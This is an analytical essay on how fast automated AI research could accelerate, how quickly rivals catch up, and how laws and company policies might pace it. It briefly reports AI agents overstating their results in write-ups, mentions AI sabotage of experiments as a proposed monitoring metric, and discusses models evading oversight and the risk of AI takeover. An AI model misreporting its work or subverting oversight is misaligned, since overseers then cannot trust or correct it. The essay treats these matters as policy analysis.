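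People have misjudged how much AI speeds up their work before. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and some without. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

A trial like that would be the obvious way to check the figure of 12, but it has become hard to run. METR (2026) started a larger one in August 2025, and more and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The trial underestimates the benefit if the developers who benefit most stay away, so METR no longer trusts the results as a measure of the current effect.

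Surveys avoid that problem, but their results depend on the question asked. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, and asked how much more value they created with AI. It distinguished this from how much longer the same work would have taken without AI. For example, a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of two working days gains 16-fold in speed, but the gain in value could be tiny if the researcher would never have bothered to make the chart by hand. Respondents reported an average value uplift of around 2.

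Anthropic's earlier surveys had similar weaknesses. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. That survey used different questions and covered earlier models, so the criticism doesn't carry over directly to the October polls, but those polls were informal and are unlikely to be more reliable.

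The match between 10 and 12 is therefore less impressive than it looks, because one number comes from a chain of assumptions that could easily have given 4 or 27, and the other comes from quick answers to a question that people are known to answer badly.

### Why a doubled pace does not show that r is above 1

A doubling means that research effort has become much more productive. Whether r is above 1 depends on how much the better software then raises research effort again, and how much harder the remaining ideas are to find.

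Suppose two companies both have a λ of 0.8, but β is 1 at the first and 0.6 at the second. Then r is 0.8 at the first and 1.33 at the second. If AI suddenly multiplies research effort by 2.4 at both, the pace of progress doubles at both, so measuring it that month would not distinguish them. If AI then takes over all the research, progress gradually slows at the first company and accelerates at the second.

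Outside inputs make the measurement harder to interpret. Anthropic's models improve partly because the company trains them with more computing power, and better models are better research assistants. Some of the growth in uplift may therefore come from chips the company bought. METR ruled out a faster increase in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but even a steady increase contributes to the uplift. The acceleration is self-sustaining only if it would continue without that contribution.

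The staff surveys allow a crude check. Kwa, a METR researcher, cites an Anthropic survey from March 2026 in which the median respondent reported an uplift of 4. The October polls gave an average of 12. Taken at face value, this threefold rise in seven months is about 6.6-fold a year. In the example above, uplift had to grow ninefold a year to keep software progress at double its old pace. On these numbers, uplift was growing fast enough to sustain most of the acceleration but not to increase it.

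This is weak evidence because the two surveys used different questions and different kinds of average. It does show that an uplift can rise very quickly without progress accelerating any further. Better evidence for a strong feedback loop would be progress that kept speeding up, to three and then four times the old pace, while staff and chips grew no faster than before.

### More code and more research

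The companies' own figures mostly measure activity. In its June post on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, up from 2.5 times at the end of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, since researchers also have to think, read, plan experiments and interpret the results. Kwa tried to work out what it does mean. He assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI doesn't help with anything else. With an elasticity of 1 between coding and other work, the uplift is

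8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The answer changes surprisingly little with other elasticities, as Kwa's results in this table show.

| Elasticity between code and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 | 4.2-fold | 95% | 3.07 |

In the top row, extra code is not very useful without more of the other work. Researchers would spend less time coding, so code output could rise eightfold only if each hour of coding had become far more productive. In the bottom row, code can replace most other work, so researchers spend nearly all their time coding and a smaller speed-up produces the same amount of code. The two differences roughly cancel out. Anthropic could narrow the range further by publishing how much time its researchers now spend coding.

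Kwa's calculation assumes that the new code is as good as the old, which is doubtful. In the early-2025 trial, the ten developers who did tasks both with and without AI wrote more lines with it (central estimate 1.83 times as many). If AI inflates Anthropic's line counts to the same extent, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4-fold. Adjusting for AI helping more with unimportant code than important code lowers the uplift to about 2.

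Some of the new code may also matter little. Kwa mentions that people at METR now have AI build web interfaces for minor purposes, or redo a project's entire statistical analysis as a single check. Others may write more code because it has become more fun. His central estimate is about 2.5, which some of his colleagues dispute.

That is far below Cotra's figure of 10, but Kwa's estimate is for an earlier period (the spring, before the newest internal models) and counts only help with coding. To reach 10 in his model, with coding still half the job, researchers might, for example, produce 20 times as much code and do five times as much of everything else. An uplift that large therefore requires AI to help greatly with the thinking as well. If it doesn't, the labour uplift must be well below 10, and either labour matters more than Cotra assumes or METR has overestimated the acceleration.

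Kwa's figure also explains how the amount of code could rise eightfold while AI was, as Anthropic said in April, well short of doubling the company's progress. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55, an uplift of 2.8 makes research and development only about 1.8 times as fast. A doubling would need an uplift of about 3.5. That threshold is much lower than Cotra's 10, mainly because Kwa defines the doubling in terms of research output and leaves out Cotra's steps for training compute and for ideas getting harder to find.

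According to Anthropic's more recent figures on research itself, in early 2026 Claude did almost none of the company's work from start to finish. By August it did about a quarter, under human supervision. If that quarter had taken no time and nothing else had changed, research would have gone only 1.33 times as fast. Most of any larger gain must come from help with the other three quarters. Staff similarly told METR in interviews that AI mainly assists people.

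The evidence from OpenAI is more mixed. The share of its research computing power that goes to internal coding by AI has risen a hundredfold, but this measures the computing power used, not the results. Naam compares the benchmark trends with data on real tasks, which look less dramatic.

### When agents work alone

Tests of AI agents doing research by themselves have given much less impressive results. METR tried to express the difference in money as an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the human only below that budget.

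METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours of human work for a 1% speed-up, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. People spent most of that time on ideas that failed.

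Six AI models then started from an already highly optimised version of the training program, each with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no improvement distinguishable from random noise. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, so beyond a fairly small budget, paying a person was cheaper. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle but that many were not very original.

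The human cost in this comparison is very uncertain, and the models were not the newest, but models also did badly on a more ambitious test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether they could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

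Poor judgement also limited the agents that Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested in July. The agents could do the engineering but gave up their best ideas too early.

These results are compatible with a large acceleration at Anthropic because people there still choose the directions and throw out the failures. Suppose one in ten research ideas works, whether an agent or a researcher tests it. An agent that tests a single idea alone will fail nine times out of ten. A researcher who tests one idea a week will wait ten weeks on average for a success. If agents test ten ideas a week for the researcher, who can recognise which ones worked, the average wait falls to a week, even though nine in ten of the agents' ideas still fail.

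The example requires enough chips for ten experiments a week and a person who can tell real improvements from spurious ones. Telling them apart is hard when agents overstate their results, as they did in Epoch AI's test. Checking ten write-ups could take much of the time that the agents saved.

The two kinds of evidence also come from different models. Anthropic's researchers were using internal systems that no outside tester had, while the speedrun agents were older and had limited budgets. Some of the gap between the results may therefore close once outsiders can test the newer models.

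According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role at Anthropic. Repeating the outside tests with each new generation of models would show whether that is changing. If agents matched researchers on open-ended problems while Anthropic's pace stayed near double, a lack of judgement could no longer explain why the pace wasn't rising further, and a shortage of experiments would be the more likely cause.

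## How quickly rivals and other countries catch up

METR's estimate of a doubled pace applies to one company, Anthropic. If other developers can match Anthropic's models within weeks, the speed-up will soon spread to them. If they need a year, Anthropic could go through most of an intelligence explosion before anyone else has started.

### How capabilities spread

The simplest way to catch up is to download a rival's model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough chips can run the model and build on it. Most leading Chinese companies release their best models this way, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

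Ideas leak out of closed companies more slowly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how researchers publish papers, gossip, change employers and work out rivals' methods from public information. Knowing that something is possible also makes it much easier to discover independently. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies built their own within months, sometimes with several times less computing power.

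Researchers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, but so far this has helped the United States more than China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian cites a study of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. Of these, 87 still did in 2025.

A developer can also train its model on the answers of a better one, which the industry loosely calls distillation. CNAS (2026) notes that this is often legitimate, as when a company makes a smaller version of its own model. The dispute is about companies that do it without permission. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports Anthropic's finding that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Training on a stronger model's answers can improve a model substantially. A small DeepSeek model's score on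 a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model.

Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that distillation mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the big gains come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which followers have to do themselves. Epoch AI accepts that followers need their own reinforcement learning, but guesses that distillation still reduces the computing power they need several-fold.

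Stealing a model's weights would be faster than any of this, because the thief gets a finished model. Parrack (2026) warns in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the leading companies are not on track to secure their models against a hostile state.

Followers face delays even when they know what to do. Epoch AI points out that a company that instantly understood a rival's new method might still need three months to train a model with it. Copying hasn't freed followers from running their own experiments either. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs.

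Leaders can also give their rivals less to copy. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect anyone collecting their models' answers in bulk. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Anthropic's early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data collected by 90–99%. But Chinese users can buy access through resellers, and customers who use a model for coding can still see which files it edits and which tests it runs. This makes coding, which matters a great deal for the software loop, one of the hardest skills to keep from rivals.

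### How large the gap is

Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards of Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that this gap had widened slightly since October 2025. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months.

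These two figures differ less than they appear to. The leading open models of 2026 are mostly Chinese, so the best Chinese model is very unlikely to have been further behind this year than the best open one. The seven-month average is probably longer because it includes earlier years.

Estimates of the gap also depend on who tests the models. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April, it estimated that it was three to six months behind the leaders, the Council on Foreign Relations reports. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which used some private tests, estimated that the model was about eight months behind, according to The Decoder.

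Even when the scores are agreed, the measured lag depends on which US model is used for comparison. Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Counting from Gemini 3 Pro gives a lag of five months, and counting from GPT-5 gives more than eight. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* avoids this choice by fitting smooth trends to the Chinese and US models.

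Percentages are even less informative, because a small gap can represent many months of progress. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported in October that the performance gap had shrunk to about 3%, the lowest on record. But GPT-5.5 scores only 5% higher than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, even though OpenAI released it more than eight months later.

The most recent evidence suggests that China is falling further behind. The Chinese model Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, was six to seven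 months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and suggested that the gap could reach nine months. The best Chinese model was then 18 points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's index. In August, the best Chinese model had been about three points behind Claude Opus 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, but Artificial Analysis has since changed its tests, which may account for part of the difference.

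All these comparisons use released models, so they can understate the leader's advantage. ChinaTalk notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. If an American company waits three months to release a model and a Chinese company waits one, a seven-month gap between releases is a nine-month gap between finished models. ChinaTalk also adds two months to the American lead.

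The part of the lead that comes from unreleased models matters most for an intelligence explosion, because a company can use an unreleased model for its own research, while followers can't distil it until it is released. Benchmarks may also overstate how far followers have caught up. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do well on the tests their developers targeted and worse on other work.

### Why the gap isn't larger

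The gap between American and Chinese AI is surprisingly small given how many more chips American companies have. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top US developers have about 16 times as much AI computing power as their Chinese rivals. The institute calculates from the past relationship between computing power and capability that this should give the US developers a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times as much is four doublings, so each doubling adds about three and a quarter months to the lead.

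The institute estimates that distillation recovers half of the 13 months. On the same scale, six and a half months is two doublings, so distillation would help Chinese developers as much as quadrupling their computing power. This fits Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving, and the remaining six and a half months is close to the measured gap.

The fit is encouraging, but the estimate for distillation relies heavily on a few experiments, and the ratio of computing power is uncertain. Parrack puts the computing advantage of the United States as a whole at about nine to one, which would imply a lead of only ten months before accounting for distillation. ChinaTalk suggests that copying probably shortens the lead by somewhat more than six and a half months, because followers can also wait for the price of training data to fall. It rejects the explanation that Chinese companies are more efficient,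 since companies with more chips can test more ideas and can also use the ones their rivals publish.

If distillation is as valuable as the institute thinks, the new defences against it should cause Chinese models to fall well behind over the next year. However, the United States has restricted access to chips at about the same time, so it may be hard to tell which change caused any lag.

### Where China can get chips

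China could escape American controls by making its own advanced chips, but it lacks the machines. Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, and the best machines for this use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it has never been able to export one to China. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can make chips down to the 7-nanometre generation, which the Taiwanese company TSMC began producing in 2018. China has imported many DUV machines but can't yet build its own that perform as well.

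In June 2026, the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* used ASML's history to estimate when Chinese machines will be in large-scale commercial use. One method compares Chinese machines with ASML's earlier ones. A Chinese DUV prototype reported in 2025 resembled ASML's machines of 2007, and ASML needed another 8 to 11 years to reach 7 nanometres, which gives 2033–2036 for China. The other method starts from the date China began and adds the time the whole industry took.

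| Milestone | Comparing machines | Comparing industries |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese DUV machines making 7-nanometre chips | 2033–2036 | 2032–2038 |
| Chinese EUV machines making 5-nanometre chips | 2037–2039 | 2038–2044 |

Other forecasts are earlier. TrendForce (2026) reports that the bank UBS expects Chinese DUV machines in volume within two to five years but thinks EUV machines are unlikely within a decade. According to Tom's Hardware, Beijing is aiming for the first chips from a Chinese EUV machine in 2028, but people involved consider 2030 more realistic. Making a first working chip is much easier than commercial production. ASML had early EUV machines in 2006, but its customers did not use EUV commercially until 2019.

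A forecast based on one company's history could easily be off by several years. China already knows which approaches worked for ASML, employs some of its former staff and has hacked it repeatedly. But Chinese suppliers are less experienced, and Chinese chipmakers have been reluctant to use domestic machines. AI might speed up the engineering, although much of the work requires physical experiments. If an intelligence explosion happens before 2030, though, Chinese EUV machines will probably come too late to affect it.

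For now, Chinese developers have to use weaker domestic chips or get foreign ones. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do up to 50 quadrillion. The United States allows some sales of older chips, such as Nvidia's H200, but Beijing has avoided them to protect its own industry, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

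Chinese companies also rent American chips in South-East Asian data centres and obtain smuggled ones. In September, NDTV reported that the Trump administration had held back from tougher measures against smuggling in the region, partly because China could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports. By late November, after a scandal involving Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, the US Department of Commerce had tightened its rules on renting chips. Tom's Hardware cites reports that data centres in the region then had spare capacity and that Zhipu had postponed its releases.

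This is fairly good evidence that rented chips mattered. Smuggling is harder to assess because smugglers conceal their shipments. Anthropic attributes the small gap to Chinese talent, loopholes in the export controls and distillation, but it competes with the companies it accuses. On the Institute for Progress's scale, Chinese developers would gain about three and a quarter months if smuggled chips doubled their computing power.

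### What happens to the gap when the leader speeds up

Suppose a rival is four months behind the leader and both move at today's pace, so the leader is four months of progress ahead. The leader then automates its research and becomes ten times as fast, while the rival keeps its old pace until it reaches the point where the leader sped up. The table measures progress in months at today's pace.

| Months since the leader sped up | Leader's position | Rival's position | Lead |
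|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | −3 | 13 |
| 2 | 20 | −2 | 22 |
| 3 | 30 | −1 | 31 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

After four months, the rival can do what the leader could do at the start. It is still four months behind by the calendar, so a measure like Epoch AI's would show no change. But at its old pace, the rival would need forty months to reach the leader's current level. If the rival now speeds up tenfold too, the lead stays at forty months of progress at the old pace. Ord argues that such a widening gap makes it more likely that the winner takes all.

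Faster spread would reverse the effect. The rival would have to copy each advance within 12 days to hold the lead to four months of progress, and most channels are far too slow. If training took three months, the rival would be thirty months of progress behind even if it knew the recipe from the first day. A delay as long as AlphaFold 2's would leave it seventy months behind. Only published or stolen weights would arrive quickly enough.

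If the rival steals the leader's newest model at the end of the fourth month, the forty-month lead disappears, but the rival still has fewer chips. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast with equally capable AI. If the leader continues at ten times today's pace, the rival advances at about 5.3 times today's pace. The lead then grows by 4.7 months of progress every month, so the leader needs more than eight months to rebuild it, and a second theft would erase it again.

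### One leader, a close race or wide access

If one developer stays far ahead, the forecast of an intelligence explosion depends mostly on that company's chips, methods and decisions. Parrack's figures imply that the speed of research rises roughly with the square root of computing power, so a developer with all the chips that four equal rivals would otherwise share would work about twice as fast as each of them. But the forecast would be fragile, because a failed training run or a decision to stop at that one company could delay the explosion.

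American companies are currently in something closer to a race. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but the next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. In a close race, the date of an intelligence explosion depends less on any one company, because another would probably reach it soon afterwards. The explosion itself might be slower, since companies that keep secrets repeat one another's experiments, although leaks and staff moves would offset some of this duplication.

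A race also leaves less room for caution. Qian quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

Wide access would give many more people strong models, but few of them would have enough chips to run an intelligence explosion of their own. If the square-root relationship held over such a large range, which is doubtful, a group with a hundredth of the leader's chips would progress a tenth as fast with the same model. Wide access would therefore reduce the leader's advantage in capability but have little effect on its pace at first.

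Free models could eventually slow the leaders by taking their customers, which would leave less money for chips. There is little sign of this yet. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Checks on power and the difficulty of enforcing limits

Chan and colleagues worry that an intelligence explosion could let a state turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. Rivals who expected this might threaten or attack that state first. Inside a country, a company or a branch of government with secret access to the best AI could overpower the institutions meant to restrain it. These dangers would be smaller if others had comparable systems.

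But capabilities may not spread quickly enough to provide that protection. A rival four months behind might constrain the leader at today's pace of progress, but would barely do so if progress were ten times faster. Matching the leader's models would not be enough to match its power, either. Parrack calculates that if Chinese and American AI were equally capable, the United States could run about nine times as much of it.

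As AI capabilities spread, limits on AI development become harder to enforce. A government can inspect a handful of companies, but it can't recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A limit on one developer also achieves less when others are close behind and free to continue. According to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic defended its measures against distillation partly by arguing that Chinese developers were releasing near-frontier models without safeguards against misuse.

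Developers of open-weight models don't always release the weights immediately. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risks. Such a delay gives defenders time to fix vulnerabilities, but it only works if no other developer releases an equally capable model first.

The case that finished models will spread is therefore stronger than the case that the means of running an intelligence explosion will. It would be harder for one actor to dominate if several countries and institutions had good models. If many developers also had enough chips to automate their own research, any limit on the pace of that research would have to apply to all of them.

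## How company limits and national law would change the pace

The models behind the early forecasts leave out regulation. The standard model, Chan and colleagues' calculation of a tenfold speed-up, Forethought's simulation and the AI Futures Model all describe what happens if companies automate research as fast as they can. Their dates therefore depend on nobody intervening. The Forecasting Research Institute's panellists could allow for any laws they expected, which may partly explain why their dates are later, though nobody has measured how much.

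### Which rules reach the feedback loop

A strict law on releasing AI models may not slow an intelligence explosion. If a government required companies to test every new model for a year before releasing it, a developer could still use the model for its own research from the first day. The software loop would then run at full speed while the public had only year-old models. The developer would earn less, which would eventually mean fewer chips, but its rivals would also be unable to distil its newest models.

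A rule has to apply inside the company to slow the loop. It could limit how much computing power goes to research, which models may do the research, or how much capability may rise in a given period. The table shows what such rules would do in the earlier hypothetical case, where λ is 0.8, r is 1.33, AI does all the research and the first doubling of software quality takes six months.

| Rule | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
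|---|---|---|---|
| None, or only a limit on public release | 6 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| Half the computing power for research | 10 months | 3.0 months | 61 months |
| A fifth of the computing power for research | 22 months | 6.2 months | 126 months |
| Only models at least nine months old may do research | 11 months | 4.7 months | 69 months |
| At most one doubling every six months | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |

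A cut in computing power lengthens every doubling by the same factor. An age limit gets stricter as progress speeds up, because a nine-month-old model is then further behind the newest one. The age limit makes the first doubling 1.8 times as long and the tenth 2.7 times as long. It also sets a minimum length for each round of the loop, which prevents progress from becoming infinite at month 46, as it otherwise does in the mathematical model. A speed limit has no effect until progress would exceed it, and then it holds progress to steady exponential growth.

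The age-limit row assumes that software had been doubling every six months before the rule began. All the rows count only the work of automated researchers as research effort. If experiments matter as much as labour, an age limit would slow progress less than the table suggests, because it doesn't restrict the chips used for experiments.

### What existing laws cover

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examined how American and European rules treated internal deployment as of January 2026. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address it most directly. Both laws define deployment as making a model available to someone outside the company, so the duty to publish a transparency report begins with release. But large developers must explain how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around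 human oversight. They must also send the state a confidential summary of these assessments every quarter.

Developers must also review their assessments before they decide to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither California's law nor New York's defines the word, so a company could argue that a model doing much of its research is still in testing. New York requires large developers to register, and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. California doesn't require registration and allows 15 days to report incidents, but it protects employees who raise concerns.

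Kwon and Casper object that an internal model can change every day as the company trains it further and connects it to new tools. The company itself decides which changes are big enough to disclose, and the state receives summaries without the underlying data. Quarterly reports would also be infrequent relative to the pace of an explosion. By the tenth doubling in the table's first row, software improves more than threefold between reports.

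European law is less clear. The EU's AI Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but its duties for general-purpose models begin only when a developer places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper think most internal models are covered anyway, because a recital (an explanatory note in the Act) counts a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a working system. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the same recital excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market, though it also finds arguments for covering internal models. The exclusion matters a great deal for an intelligence explosion, because a developer could claim that it uses its automated researchers only for research and development.

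Developers can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with EU law. The code requires signatories to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, but they choose their own risk levels and decide when a model has changed enough to need a new assessment. They must give regulators a detailed report only when they put a model on the market. For a model used only inside the company, regulators mostly see reports of serious incidents and a general description of the company's procedures.

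As Kwon and Casper describe them, none of these laws limits how much computing power a company can use for automated research or how fast its models can improve. A federal bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the government demand a developer's code and model weights, but its ban on deployment would apply only when a model left the developer's custody. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 also focuses on release. The consultancy FGS Global (2026) says it creates a voluntary framework for developers to engage with the government before releasing a model.

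### Measuring automation

Governments would need to know how far automation has gone before they could limit it sensibly. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures and suggest four for confidential reporting to governments:

- how much companies rely on AI for high-stakes decisions, such as which training runs to start
- how often AI systems try to subvert the research, for example by sabotaging an experiment
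- how companies divide their computing power among research activities
- what share of research spending goes on computing power

The measures are most useful together. A company that let AI make more of its important decisions would be more worrying if it were also finding more defects in AI-written work. Chan and colleagues also want companies to report how they divide spending between people, experiments and automated researchers, which would let outsiders estimate r much more accurately.

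Deciding what to do with the numbers is harder. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) asks what values would indicate excessive risk, and notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said when its published metrics would trigger limits. Until someone answers that question, reporting the metrics will improve forecasts of the pace without changing it.

Chan and colleagues list several government powers that would change the pace. Governments could require independent tests before a company uses a model internally, or limit how much capabilities may increase within a given period. They could also arrange with data-centre operators to pause particular research workloads. Chan and colleagues want these measures ready in advance because an explosion would move faster than ordinary lawmaking. They present the measures as options and don't say how strict any limit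 should be.

### Direct limits on automated research

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) is much more specific. It responds to a July letter that asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. Over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter, by the Institute for Progress' count.

The simplest proposal is a temporary pause, during which companies would have to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers. The group sees this as a stopgap. Companies could generate training data before the pause, and their staff could still find cheaper ways to run models during it. Companies would also keep adding chips, because customers would keep paying. If the stock of chips continued to double every seven months, it would grow 3.3-fold during a one-year pause. With λ at 0.8, automated research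 would restart at about 2.6 times its earlier pace.

A longer-lasting rule would divide each company's computing power. At least 70% would go to outside customers and 25% to safety research, with the results and most of the code published. That leaves 5% for improving capabilities. The group assumes that the safety research would accidentally improve capabilities by as much as another 5% would, making the effective share 10%. If a company had previously used half its computing power for capabilities, the rule would cut that share to a fifth of its earlier level, and the ten doublings in the table would take more than ten years instead of three.

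The group requires publication because regulators can't easily tell safety research from capabilities research. A company that secretly used this share for capabilities research would pay for the work and then have to give its competitors the results. Unfortunately, foreign competitors could read them too. The group suggests starting with a share of about 5% and raising it if most of the published work is about safety.

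A fixed division of computing power adds most of the extra time too early. In the table, the cut to a fifth adds 16 months to the first doubling but only four and a half months to the tenth. The AI Futures Project would prefer to have the extra time near the end, when AI is more dangerous but can also do more of the safety research.

An age limit is better in this respect. The group's best guess is that companies should do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then probably get new models before the developer's own researchers could use them. Sceptics might accept the rule, since it would have little effect if progress stayed slow. But auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, and the same model may also do the company's ordinary programming.

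The group would ideally limit the danger itself. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work in the coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below a set level. In the group's example with three companies, the period from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The rule reduces that chance to 40%, which the group says means an average risk of about 1% a month.

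That figure is correct if each company runs a 1% risk every month for 18 months. If the rule stretched the period to 30 months, each company would have to hold its risk to about 0.6% a month to keep the total at 40%. Even 0.6% a month is far higher than the one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour that US aviation rules allow. Such a limit would reward a company for choosing safer methods as well as for waiting, but it would depend on estimates that nobody can yet make reliably.

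The AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits should begin around the Automated Coder milestone. Its members disagree about whether to impose strict limits now, but all of them want to try moderate ones.

### When a government could step in

Anthropic's proposals to lawmakers are narrower. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) lists automated research as one of four risks that developers should test for, alongside biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Companies would report on these risks every six months and include any internal model that was substantially riskier than the ones they sold. The suggested penalties, such as fines and bans on deploying further models, mostly concern deployment.

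In October, Politico reported that Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in Congress. Under the bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could halt its development or internal use.

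The draft law could therefore apply to a company's internal activities, but only once a disaster was close. The reported grounds for blocking a model do not include automated research, so a tenfold acceleration in research would not by itself justify blocking one. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, and the court would need time after that.

Critics quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* objected most strongly to the draft bill's effect on the states. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin said that it appeared to stop states from suspending a model's development or internal use, while making it very hard for the federal government to do so. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, said that the draft was weaker than some state laws on internal use. The draft would also override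 state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Anthropic had written in June that Congress should replace state laws only with a rigorous federal system. After the criticism, the company told The Next Web that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that wording.

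Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft pretty reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in the summer, especially in its powers to write new rules and shut models down in an emergency. He also criticised it for not requiring auditors to be licensed by the government, which would let companies choose the least demanding auditors. But he thought there might be a good reason to keep the emergency powers weak, because a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse stronger ones.

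### What companies have promised

Companies can act faster than Congress. Anthropic's safety policy already has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which is met if a large enough speed-up has happened or is expected. On 10 November 2026, days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The policy requires stronger precautions once the threshold is met, but these slow AI research only if they take computing power or staff away from it.

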